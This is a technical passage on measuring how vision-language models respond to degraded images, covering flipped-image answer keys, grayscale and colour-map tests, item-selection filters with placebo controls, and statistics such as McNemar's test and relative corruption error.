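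Developers have corrected labels for flipped images since at least 2018. *Pythia v0.1* (2018), a model that won a visual question answering competition, was trained partly on mirrored images, and its developers swapped the words "left" and "right" in the matching questions and answers. *SVQA-R1* (2025) also pairs flipped images with reversed answers. Swapping these words isn't always enough. It would turn "Is there any cake left?" into "Is there any cake right?", and it would miss questions that contain neither word, such as one about the time on a mirrored clock.

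Saxena and colleagues included left-right and upside-down flips in their benchmark and scored every changed image against the original answer. Left-right flips lowered the average score by 6.9 points on MMBench and 3.6 on MMMU-Pro, and upside-down flips lowered it by 10.3 and 4.2. They infer from the upside-down result that VLMs have strong priors about image orientation.

Stale labels could explain a good part of the MMBench drop. The nine main models averaged about 88% on clean MMBench images. If a flip reverses the answer to a question, and a model handles the flipped image as well as the original, it will give the new answer about 88% of the time. It can then score at most 12% under the old key, a loss of 76 to 88 points on such questions. If 8 to 9% of the questions were like this, they would account for the whole 6.9-point drop without any weakness in the models.

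The true share of MMBench answers that a flip reverses is unclear, but *SIGMA* (2026) found that 5.7% of the image-editing instructions it examined contained expressions such as "left" or "right" that a flip makes wrong. If the same share of MMBench answers were reversed, scores would fall by 4.4 to 5.1 points solely because the answer key was out of date. This is only a rough estimate. MMBench deliberately asks where objects are, which would raise the share, but some questions that mention a side keep their answer after a flip.

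The explanation works less well for the other results. On MMMU-Pro, where the models averaged 36% on clean images, a flip would have to change the correct answer to at least 10% of the questions to cause a loss of 3.6 points. Mirrored writing in diagrams seems a more likely cause there. Upside-down pictures are also unusual, so Saxena and colleagues may well be right about part of that drop.

Someone could settle this without new model runs by marking the flip-sensitive questions in the MMBench sample, correcting their answers and scoring the existing replies again. Any remaining loss on questions whose answers did not change would reflect a real difficulty with flipped pictures.

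The same correction matters for training, since Saxena and colleagues recommend adding flipped images to the training data. SIGMA, which marks the edited parts of an image, was originally trained on flipped images with unchanged instructions. When its developers retrained it without flipping the images whose instructions mentioned a side, its agreement with masks drawn by people rose from 77.4 to 78.7% on one set of images and from 72.1 to 72.6% on another. The gains are small, but the mismatch had affected only about 3% of the training samples.

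### A "correct" colour with no colour in the picture

A banana is still recognisable in a grayscale photograph, and bananas are usually yellow. If the question is "What colour is the banana?", a model can answer "yellow" from its language prior alone. If the question only mentions "the object", the model has to recognise the banana by its shape before it can infer the colour from general knowledge. A no-image baseline reveals the guess in the first case but misses it in the second, because the model needs the picture to identify the object. The answer key for the original colour photograph marks "yellow" as correct in both cases.

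Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), a different team from the one behind *LIBERO-MOR*, asked models about visible and usual colour separately in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*. They collected up to five images for each of 708 object classes that have one typical, or canonical, colour, and converted the images to grayscale. They then asked three open VLMs "What color is the object in this image?", with "gray" as the expected answer. They also asked what colour the object typically has in the real world, and what the object was. For each class, they counted the answer a model gave for most of the images as its answer.

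| Correct answers on grayscale images (%) | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible colour | 23.4 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Canonical colour | 44.5 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| Name of the object | 53.0 | 57.1 | 61.3 |

All three models did badly on visible colour, although the same one-word answer was right every time. Chen and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the objects' usual colours, or a general preference for certain replies, influenced the answers. They do not report how often the wrong answers named the object's usual colour, so the size of each effect is unknown. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

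The answer key for visible colour is open to question, even though the study was designed around the problem of what the right answer is after degradation. The 708 classes include 99 that are usually white and 69 that are usually black. A white swan in a grayscale photograph still looks white, yet "white" counts as wrong. Even if Molmo received credit for all 168 of these classes, it would score below 48%, so the key can't explain most of its errors.

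PaliGemma's 4.1% on canonical colour is oddly low, because a model that always replied "white" would have scored 14%. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the canonical colour from the model's internal activity, and it was right for 43.2% of the classes. PaliGemma therefore had information about the canonical colour but rarely gave that colour in its replies. Chen and colleagues mention output format among the factors that affect such replies.

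Some of this knowledge comes from the image encoder. Chen and colleagues applied probes to five image encoders, with no language model attached, and the probes predicted the usual colour of objects in grayscale images 40 to 44% of the time. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, did slightly better than the others. Chen and colleagues also tested objects that had been recoloured before the images were converted to grayscale. The probes could still recover the object's usual colour, but hardly ever the false one. An encoder can therefore learn which colours go with which shapes, and a "correct" colour in a grayscale test need not come from language.

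To find out whether a model reads colour from the picture, a study should use objects with no usual colour, such as mugs and cars, or objects shown in the wrong colour. If an object is only partly coloured, someone has to decide how much red makes an apple red, a question *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) explores with line drawings. People who relabel images also need clear instructions, because studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that knowing an object can affect the colour people see in it.

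### Recolouring that should change nothing

With some medical images, by contrast, the right answer stays the same even if the colours change completely. An X-ray machine records one intensity for each point. Software may then turn the intensities into colours using a lookup table, or colour map, but the choice of map doesn't depend on the patient. A model that finds a collapsed lung in the gray version should also find it in the purple and yellow one.

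Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, tested this with six colour maps, including gray, and four large VLMs: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B. They first made sure that the answers should stay the same by leaving out questions about colour and choosing maps that get brighter as the intensity rises. Almost every intensity also has its own colour, so the recoloured image holds practically the same information as the gray one.

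Their measure does not need an answer key. For one image and one question, let $p_k$ be the distribution of a model's answers under colour map $k$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions over all $K$ maps. Mutual Colormap Dependence is

$$\mathrm{MCD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. The formula takes the variation across all maps and subtracts the variation that remains when the map is fixed. MCD is zero only if every map produces the same distribution of answers. For one chest X-ray, Claude gave one answer every time under three of the maps and the opposite answer every time under the other three. If its true distributions match those replies, its MCD for that image is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

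Vohra and colleagues asked each model one question about each of 64 chest X-rays, three times under every colour map. All four models' answers depended on the map, even though every prompt told them to ignore it. For Claude, at least one coloured map changed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 images, whereas resampling its answers to the gray image would have changed it on only about four. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 16 and about five. Gemini's majority answer changed on 14 images, which resampling alone could explain, although the overall test did detect a small dependence on the map.

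Most of the changes in answers didn't show up in average accuracy. Claude was right 56% of the time on gray images and between 49 and 58% on the coloured ones, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% to between 32 and 41%, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Accuracy also depends on labels that software extracted from text, which contain errors, while changed answers can be counted without those labels.

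Another test asked for the exact number of cell nuclei in a microscope picture. GPT-5.4 and Qwen gave mostly different numbers even when they saw the same gray image six times, and recolouring added no detectable disagreement. Without the comparison with repeated gray images, both models would have looked extremely sensitive to colour.

The study doesn't establish why the answers changed. The maps differ in contrast as well as hue, and a purple chest X-ray is unusual. Vohra and colleagues suggest comparing recolouring with other harmless changes, such as moving the image by one pixel. If those changes altered as many answers, the models would be unstable in general rather than especially sensitive to colour maps.

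## Selecting the test items

A model gives the same answer to most questions whether a photograph is in colour or grayscale, so researchers who want to study errors caused by missing colour have to search a large set of items to find them. The search is hard because models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the degradation.

### The right-to-wrong filter

Sieker and colleagues used a right-to-wrong filter, which excludes items that the model already got wrong in colour, because grayscale can't have caused those errors, and items that it still got right in grayscale, because they contain no error to study. They accept that such models have other weaknesses that nobody can control, but argue that the filter lets them attribute the remaining errors to "a particular error source", the missing colour.

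Sieker and colleagues' final set has 128 items, half from CLEVR-X, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects, and half from VQA-X, which pairs ordinary photographs with open-ended questions. Of the 64 CLEVR-X questions, 59 mention colour, but only 3 of the 64 VQA-X questions do. A question can depend on colour without mentioning it ("What season is it?" may be one), but it is less certain that failures on the VQA-X half were due to colour. Sieker and colleagues do not report how many items they screened, and they report no repeated runs.

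The cause of an error matters in the test of people, because a participant who doesn't blame colour recognition is right if the error had nothing to do with colour.

Items can pass the filter by chance. Suppose a researcher screens 1,000 items. For 60 of them, the model needs colour, and it is right 90% of the time in colour and 10% of the time in grayscale. For another 300, its randomly sampled answers vary from run to run and are right 60% of the time with either version. Its answers to the other 640 never change.

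With one run of each version, the filter keeps 60 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49, of the colour items. It also keeps 300 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 72, of the unstable ones. About 60% of the "induced" errors are then chance, although every one of them meets the rule. Asking for the same result several times removes most of the chance errors:

| Right answers required in colour / wrong answers required in grayscale | Colour items kept | Unstable items kept | Share due to chance |
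|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 48.6 | 72.0 | 60% |
| 2 / 2 | 39.4 | 17.3 | 31% |
| 3 / 3 | 31.9 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 5 / 5 | 20.9 | 0.2 | 1% |

The strictest rule also loses about two-thirds of the items the researcher wanted, so a looser one works better when items are scarce. If the researcher runs each version five times and keeps the items with at least four right answers in colour and at least four wrong ones in grayscale, about 51 colour items and 9 unstable ones remain. This rule finds more colour items than a single run does, and only 15% of the selected items are there by chance.

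Even a study with a single run per version can estimate its chance errors by counting the items that change from wrong to right. In the invented example, about 72 unstable items also go from wrong to right, along with fewer than one of the colour items, for a total of about 73. Subtracting these from the 121 changes from right to wrong suggests that the missing colour caused only about 48 of the 121. The estimate is rough, since a degradation may help with some items, but it requires no extra runs.

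In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM, on images shifted sideways by a few pixels. After the shift, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. The shift was cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other and none were lost. A researcher who kept only the items that went from right to wrong would still have collected 694 errors and attributed them to the shift.

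### Placebo changes for models that do not vary

Wani and colleagues took the option the model rated most probable, so the same image always produced the same answer. As in the severity pilot, repeating the runs would therefore not reveal any uncertainty in the model's answer.

The remedy is again a trivial change, here called a placebo change, which alters the image file but nothing the question depends on. The researcher makes several placebo copies of both the clean image and the degraded one. An item stays in the study only if the model is right on every clean copy and wrong on every degraded copy. Testing only copies of the clean image would leave in items that the model happened to fail once in grayscale.

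A placebo removes more items when the model is less stable. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, switched off random sampling and applied small changes to images from several question sets. A cyclic shift of two pixels changed one answer about whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies from "yes" to "no". On the NaturalBench set, shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 4 to 8% of the answers of five open models, and 11 to 24% of the images had at least one changed answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell within the same ranges on a smaller sample. These models are old by 2026 standards, so a study should measure the rate for its own model.

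These rates suggest that the invented example is somewhat pessimistic. If a harmless change alters 4 to 8% of answers, and about half of those go from right to wrong, chance would add 20 to 40 items out of 1,000, not the example's 72. With 49 real colour items, the chance items would still make up 29 to 45% of the selected set.

One placebo isn't enough. For each of the five models, the share of changed answers divided by the share of affected images is roughly a third. An affected image therefore kept its original answer under about two-thirds of the shifts, so a single shift would miss most of the unstable items.

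Saving the file again is the simplest placebo, and it can have a surprisingly large effect. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as safety and greenery. Tan set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero, and identical requests gave ratings that differed by only 0.011 points on average. Copies of the same photograph saved at JPEG qualities of 88 and 92, which look the same to people, got ratings that differed by 0.52 points. Ratings of two different streets in the same city differed by 1.19 points.

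Tan repeated the test in a second batch of requests. Re-encoding had about the same effect as before, 0.54 points, but ratings for identical requests now differed by 0.24 points within the batch. Ratings for the same request also differed by 0.58 points between the two batches. A company-hosted model can evidently change its behaviour between sessions, so researchers should run the clean, degraded and placebo versions in the same session.

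Re-encoding did not affect every kind of answer. When Tan asked whether a street had physically changed between two images, there were no false reports of change across 40 re-encoded pairs. With only 40 pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, but the result fits the idea that re-encoding shifts fine ratings more easily than yes-or-no judgements. A placebo test should therefore use the same questions as the main study.

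Some mild-looking changes make poor placebos. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees can alter the right answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", a question from NaturalBench. Writing on the image adds text for the model to read, and in a test by Rosenfeld and colleagues it changed GPT-4o's answer at least once on 92% of the images. A good placebo also passes through the same software as the degradation. If the program saves each grayscale image as a new JPEG file, it should also resave the colour version, so that compression affects both.

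Placebo filtering makes the test set easier than the pool it came from, because it removes unstable items, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were much more likely to be right on stable ones. A placebo also cannot show whether the remaining errors were caused by the missing colour or by the unfamiliar look of a grayscale picture.

### How BENCH-C chooses its items

The right-to-wrong filter picks items according to one model's failures, so each model needs its own set. Sui and colleagues used three small VLMs to choose the questions for BENCH-C, a single test set for many models. They designed it to favour questions on which degradation makes answers vary, whether or not those answers are right.

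1. Sui and colleagues drew 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks, balancing the sources and the types of task.

2. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to each image and recorded the answers of MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B. This gave 285 answers per question.

3. For each model and each corruption, they calculated how much the answer varied over the five severities.

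4. They kept a question only if all three models varied their answers under at least one corruption. This left 1,750 questions.

5. They gave each remaining question a novelty score, which is higher when its image and wording differ from those of the questions already chosen. The score keeps near-duplicates and a single fragile type of task from dominating the set.

6. They averaged the variation scores over all corruptions and models, added the novelty score, and kept the questions whose total was above the mean. The final set has 849 questions.

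The variation score in step 3 is a normalised form of Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a set of categories is:

$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of answer options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that chose option $k$. Suppose a question has four options and a model answers A, A, B, A, C as the severity rises. The shares are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. Their squares add up to 0.44, so the score is 4/3 × 0.56, or about 0.75. Five identical answers score 0.

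The score ignores the order of the answers, so A, A, A, B, B and A, B, A, B, A both score 0.64. In the first sequence, the model's answer changes once, at a certain strength. The second sequence follows no pattern and may only reflect an unstable item.

The score also doesn't depend on the clean answer. If a model answers A on the clean image and B at all five severities, the score is 0, even though the mildest corruption was enough to change the answer. The question can still enter BENCH-C through another corruption, but this one counts against it. A right-to-wrong filter would keep the question if A was the right answer.

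The threshold in step 4 is also low. Each model answers a question 95 times, and the question passes if just one answer differs from the others under the same corruption, so many unstable questions probably pass. A researcher could run the three models on five placebo copies of each image to get a variation score without corruption, then compare the two scores before calling a question responsive to degradation.

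#### Checking the selection

Sui and colleagues tested whether any one of the three models had determined which questions were selected. They removed each model in turn and selected the questions again from the same 1,750 candidates. Between 705 and 727 of the original 849 questions remained. When they also repeated step 4 without the removed model, between 641 and 690 remained, or 76 to 81%.

This overlap is well above chance, since two random selections of 849 from 1,750 questions would share about 412. Some of it is built in, though, because the novelty score doesn't use the models' answers, so removing a model leaves the score unchanged as long as the candidates stay the same. The check shows that no single model controls the selection, but it can't rule out a weakness that all three share, which is a real possibility because they are all small.

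For this reason, Sui and colleagues also calculated the variation score for the 13 VLMs in their main study. On the BENCH-C questions, their answers varied about as much as those of the three small models. This supports using small models for the selection, but the comparison covers only selected questions. A stronger test would also run the 13 models on a sample of the rejected questions, to see whether their answers vary less there.

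The selection made questions about web pages, maps, charts and image retrieval more common, and questions about driving and the general content of a scene less common. This makes sense for a set that favours fine detail, but BENCH-C has fewer relevant questions than the original pool for someone developing a driving system.

### Removing items that do not need the image

Questions that a model can answer from its language prior seldom pass a filter for items that go from right to wrong when the image is degraded, because the model's answer usually stays the same. They are a bigger problem in a robustness study, where they dilute the measured drop in accuracy. If 70% of the items need no image, and a degradation lowers accuracy by 20 points on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 6 points.

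Models can answer a large share of the questions in some benchmarks without seeing the images. *DatBench* (2026) gave 27 models only the text of many benchmarks and found that over 70% of the examples in its "General" category were answerable. *MMGist* (2026) gave only the questions to five models from different companies and found the highest accuracy, 66.7%, on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

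*Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed part of the image after the model had turned it into tokens, the units that its language component processes. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, removing 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. This is weaker evidence that the image doesn't matter, because a quarter of the tokens may be enough to recognise a large object. Testing the models with no image would be more direct.

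A rule for removing questions that models can answer without the image has to allow for lucky guesses. If five models guess at random on a question with four options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A rule that drops a question whenever any of the five gets it right would discard about three-quarters of the questions that can't be answered without the image.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses this strict rule, but first removes questions that invite guessing, such as those that begin with "Is" or offer a choice with "or". It then replaces each image with a white canvas and drops the item if any model under study answers correctly. The rule makes sense for open-ended factual questions because a lucky guess is much less likely.

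For multiple-choice questions, an average score is safer. MMGist samples eight answers per item from each of its five models, so a few lucky guesses among the 40 answers have little effect. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) drops an item when the average score of its image-free runs is at least two-thirds. The paper did not tune this threshold on its ranking results.

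Given a white canvas, a model may reply that it sees nothing, even though it would have guessed correctly from the text alone. Leaving out the image avoids this problem, but some models may then refuse to answer. Running both versions on a small sample shows whether the choice matters.

### Reporting results on fresh runs

A researcher who selects items because the model failed on them should not use the same answers to measure the size of the effect. In the invented example, filtering on a single run of each version leaves about 121 items. Accuracy on those runs is 100% in colour and 0% in grayscale, because the filter keeps only items the model got right in colour and wrong in grayscale. If the researcher runs the same items again, accuracy will be about 72% in colour and 40% in grayscale. The apparent loss shrinks from 100 points to 32 because the model's answers to some items vary between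 runs, and those items no longer all come out right in colour and wrong in grayscale.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An item's extreme score in one measurement is partly luck, and the luck doesn't repeat in the next one. Zhang and Long (2026) measured the effect in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* using coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. They compared the agents' success with and without "skills", extra instructions that an agent can load for a task.

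One study of agent skills set aside one run per condition, used the remaining runs to select the combinations of agent and task on which skills seemed to do harm, and repeated this with 2,000 random splits. Skills lowered the score by an average of 56.2 points on the runs used for selection, but by only 9.9 points on the runs set aside (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Some of the harm was probably real, but the selection had made it look more than five times as large. The same bias applies to any test that selects items on a noisy difference, although this study did not involve images.

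Zhang and Long also shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the runs of each combination, which removes any real effect while keeping the noise. An image study can shuffle the labels "clean" and "degraded" in the same way. If an item has five right and five wrong answers, there are 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five, and only one puts all the right answers in the clean group. With two right and two wrong answers, one of six ways does. A perfect split is therefore much stronger evidence with five runs per version than with two, though a study that screens thousands of items will still find a few perfect splits by chance.

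*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) screened 11 text benchmarks, using 30 items from each, three models and ten repetitions. It then chose three benchmarks and left the screening answers out of the main analysis. An image study with a deterministic model can't get new answers by repeating a run, but it can hold back some placebo copies during selection and report results on those.

Fresh runs matter less when people judge a fixed set of answers, as in the grayscale study, because participants see the answers the researchers selected. But such a study still needs fresh runs if it claims that the model usually fails on these items.

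### What selection costs

Fresh runs correct the size of the effect on the selected items, but they can't show how common failure is. In the invented example, accuracy on the selected items falls by 32 points in fresh runs, while grayscale lowers accuracy on the full 1,000 items by only 4.8 points. A different pool or a stricter filter would change the 32-point figure even if the model stayed the same. Sui and colleagues describe BENCH-C as a set of questions sensitive to corruption, not an estimate of how often models fail naturally.

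The screening runs already provide the missing average accuracies in colour and in grayscale. These runs cover every item in the pool, including those the filter later rejects, so the filter doesn't bias the averages. Reporting them takes one extra line. They describe only the pool, and a claim about real use would also require data on how often each kind of input occurs in practice.

Selected items also bias some comparisons. If a researcher chooses items because grayscale causes errors on them, grayscale will look worse than blur, even if blur does more damage overall. Choosing items that one model fails on biases a comparison against that model, as does using that model to choose the severity of the degradation.

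*HumanSightBench* (2026) used models to remove questions that were too easy, leaving 2,876, but it doesn't name those models, give the threshold or state how many questions they removed. The paper acknowledges that the effect on the rankings is therefore unknown. *Hierarchical Compression* gives a much clearer account of its two filters. One removes questions that every model gets right, and the other removes questions that need no image. Together they removed 115,916 of 386,324 items, including 11,247 that both filters flagged.

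The number of candidates screened is the easiest figure to report and perhaps the most useful. If researchers find 128 induced errors among 500 candidates, the degradation probably has a strong effect. If they had to search 50,000, a chance error rate of 0.3% would be enough to produce all 128.

A study that selects its items should disclose:

- where the items came from, how many it screened, and how many remained after each filter
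- the exact rule, including the number of runs, any thresholds and whether the model sampled its answers
- which models took part in the selection, and whether the results also compare them
- how many items went from wrong to right, and how many changed under a placebo
- accuracy on the full pool and, separately, on the selected items in fresh runs
- the mix of question types before and after selection

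## Measuring what the degradation changed

Sui and colleagues counted the four possible outcomes of a paired test on BENCH-C, their set of 849 corruption-sensitive questions. They pooled 13 VLMs, 19 corruptions and five severities, which gave about a million pairs.

| | Right on degraded image | Wrong on degraded image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean image | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong on clean image | 4.8% | 43.2% |

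Accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.7%, a net loss of 7.2 points. But the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 16.9% of the pairs, more than twice the net loss. The table also leaves out changes from one wrong option to another. Across the 13 models, about 24% of answers changed in some way, so these changes must account for roughly 7% of the pairs.

A study should state the denominator of each percentage it reports. The 12.0% of pairs that went from right to wrong are 23.2% of the pairs in which the model was initially right. Saxena and colleagues give two flip rates for Qwen3-VL-8B under mild glass blur, 11.7% and 10.6%, and define both in nearly the same words. Dividing 10.6 by the model's clean accuracy of 90.2% gives about 11.7%, so the higher figure is probably a percentage of only the questions the model got right on clean inputs.

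When a model gets some questions right only after the image is degraded, the gains may come from guessing rather than from the degraded image. A model that can no longer see the evidence and guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, including on some questions it used to get wrong. Sui and colleagues found that as severity rose, results got worse on questions the models had initially answered correctly and slightly better on the others. They interpret the improvement as instability, and guessing would produce the same pattern.

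They also followed each question through the five severities. They call a loss transient if a model fails at level 2 and recovers at level 3, and persistent if it stays wrong after the first failure. Persistent losses are better evidence that the degradation removed something the model needed, because an unstable answer would often change back.

### Testing whether losses exceed gains

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the items whose outcome changed. If the degradation has no net effect, losses and gains are equally likely, like heads and tails. For $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the statistic is

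$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a model answers 849 questions with clean inputs, then again under one corruption at one severity. With the corruption, 102 answers change from right to wrong and 41 change from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is (102 − 41)² / (102 + 41), or about 26. If the corruption had no net effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 26 less than once in a million runs. Accuracy falls by 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 9.9.

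The pairing makes this estimate more precise. If clean accuracy was 52%, treating the two runs as separate groups of questions would give a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 1.4. The test statistic also depends on how many answers changed. With 243 losses and 182 gains, the net loss would still be 61 questions, but the statistic would fall to 8.8. When fewer than about 25 answers change, an exact binomial test is safer.

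A significant result does not show that missing information caused the loss. In Wani and colleagues' study, the sideways shift removed nothing from the picture but produced 694 losses and 618 gains. Those counts give a statistic of 4.4, which would be significant if every answer came from a separate question. The test is also useless on items selected because their answers changed from right to wrong, since that selection excludes every gain.

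Pooling all the pairs in one McNemar test can overstate the evidence. For each model, every BENCH-C question has 95 degraded versions, all compared with the same clean answer. If all the versions of each image gave the same result, pooling them would raise the statistic from 26 to about 2,470 without adding any evidence. It is better to average the change for each question first, then repeatedly resample whole questions with replacement to see how much the overall average varies.

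If the 95 conditions were each tested at the 5% level, about five would look significant even if none had an effect. A study can avoid this by naming its main comparison in advance or by using a stricter threshold. Sui and colleagues report averages without significance tests. The overall loss they report is too large to be chance, but small differences between models could be.

### Comparing the drop with what the image contributed

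A three-point drop means little if the model gains 50 points from seeing the image, and a great deal if it gains only five. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the drop by this visual gain and call the result relative corruption error:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{degraded}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%.$$

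On MMBench, converting the images to grayscale lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and the average visual gain was 46.7 points. The relative corruption error is 3.2 / 46.7, so the models lost about 7% of the benefit they got from having the images.

Dividing the drop in score by the visual gain can reverse a comparison between question sets. Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, but the visual gain on MMMU-Pro was only 11.9 points. The blur therefore removed about 17% of the visual gain on MMBench and 46% on MMMU-Pro.

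A value above 100% means the model did worse with the degraded image than with no image at all. This can happen if a distorted picture misleads a model that would have guessed well from the text. Saxena and colleagues found two such cases, both for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, and describe the corruptions as "truly adversarial". The evidence is thin, because the model lost 7.4 points against a visual gain of 7.1, and the difference of 0.3 points is only one or two questions.

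A value below zero means that accuracy rose. Averaged over all 133 settings, the same model had a relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, but its accuracy rose by only half a point.

Small visual gains also make the ratio imprecise. If withholding the images switched a quarter of this model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a visual gain of 7.1 points measured on 532 questions would have a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points. A one-point drop could then be between 9 and 34% of the true gain. A study should always report the drop and the visual gain next to the ratio.

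### Damage to the text, or to both inputs

The text can also contribute less than expected. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image-search models on a task that imitates someone photographing an object with a phone and asking a short question, such as "What kind of fish is this?" The model must rank a matching item first among 9,085 gallery items, many of them similar. There are 1,145 queries, and the gallery and answer key stay the same when the query is degraded.

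On clean queries, the models ranked a correct item first 63.2% of the time. With typing errors and other damage to the question, the figure was between 63.5 and 63.9%. These steady scores are weak evidence of robustness, because the question mostly hurt the search, and damaging an input that doesn't help a model will seldom lower its score. Searching with the photograph alone worked better by an average of 11.2 points, because a question like "What flower is this?" raises the scores of all the flowers in the gallery. When Chen and colleagues replaced the vague question with the object's name for one model, GME-7B, the disadvantage of adding text shrank from 7.7 points to 0.2.

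Chen and colleagues also damaged the photograph and the question together. The losses from damaging each one alone add up to 6.0 points, but the average drop from damaging both was 13.6 points. They conclude that testing one input at a time cannot predict what happens when both are damaged.

This conclusion needs checking, because the paper gives different clean scores for the same models. For example, Qwen3-VL-Emb-2B has a clean score of 64.6% in the main results but 77.8% in an appendix on combined damage. If the higher score were right and the degraded scores stayed the same, that model's extra loss of 11.4 points would become a shortfall of 1.8 points. Excluding two closely related models, GME-2B and GME-7B, also cuts the average extra loss from 7.6 points to 3.5.

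### When the answer stays right but confidence falls

A model that answers a multiple-choice question gives every option a score, which software can convert into a probability. Sui and colleagues compare these probabilities before and after degradation, using two measures. The first is normalised entropy,

$$S(p) = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ and $K$ is the number of options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equally likely.

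The second measure is the gap between confidence and correctness,

$$C(p,y) = \left|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the top option is } y] - \max_k p_k\,\right|,$$

where $y$ is the right answer and the bracket equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 70% confidence, a right answer has a gap of 0.3 and a wrong one a gap of 0.7.

Sui and colleagues combine the changes in these measures, $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$, into the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS):

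$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative score means that reliability fell. The middle term adds a penalty when the gap grows while the model becomes more certain, and the last term reduces the reward when the gap shrinks while the model becomes less certain.

Suppose option A is correct, and on the clean image the model gives it a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each. Then $C$ is 0.30 and $S$ is 0.68. A mild blur lowers the probability of A to 40% and changes the others to 30%, 20% and 10%. The model still answers A, so accuracy does not change, but $C$ rises to 0.60 and $S$ to 0.92. Neither penalty applies, and the RAS is −0.30.

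Now suppose a stronger blur makes the model give 85% to option B and 5% to each of the others. Then $C$ is 0.85 and $S$ is 0.42, so the model is wrong and more certain than before. The RAS is −0.55 − (0.55 × 0.25), or about −0.69.

Sui and colleagues found that answers often stay right while the support for them weakens, though the average effect is small. When models were right both before and after degradation, their confidence in the answer fell by about two percentage points. The mean RAS was −0.019 for these answers, compared with −0.709 for answers that went from right to wrong. Weighted by the shares in the table at the start of this section, answers that stayed right account for only about a tenth of the overall decline in RAS.

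The score also ranks the 13 models almost exactly as the plain accuracy drop does, with no model moving by more than two places. Sui and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on degraded images, 55.2%, but the worst RAS. It also had the largest accuracy drop, 11.5 points, so ranking by the plain drop would also put it last.

Both measures favour weak models, which have fewer right answers to lose. Emu3-Chat lost only 4.1 points and came second on RAS, but it started at 35.2%. If guessing scores 25%, Emu3-Chat lost about 40% of its accuracy above that level, compared with 28% for Qwen2.5-VL.

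The RAS also penalizes some sensible caution. A model should usually be less confident when the picture is worse, but the score falls whenever confidence in a right answer falls. If confidence in a wrong answer drops from 90% to 40%, with the rest spread evenly over three other options, the last term cuts the reward from 0.50 to about 0.18. The two measures are therefore more informative separately than combined in one score.

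When a hosted model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. On 100 questions under one corruption, this method gave a RAS of −0.036 for Qwen3-VL-Plus, compared with −0.037 from the model's own scores. The close match supports using repeated answers as a substitute, at least for that model.

### When "I cannot tell" is the right reply

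Ordinary accuracy counts even a justified refusal as an error, and refusals can distort the other measures too. *Seeing without Looking* tested a Gemma 3 model on 300 questions about images, some with heavy noise. At the strongest noise setting, the model replied "unknown" to 78% of the questions, and its accuracy was 13%, compared with 89% on normal images and 50% with no image. The relative corruption error would be about 195%, which could be misread as a sign that the noise had badly misled the model.

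The no-image score can be misleading too. A LLaVA model in the same test also scored 50% without an image, but it got every question whose answer was "no" right and every question whose answer was "yes" wrong, apparently because it always replied "no". The paper warns that such extreme results may depend on how a model words its answers and how the software scores them.

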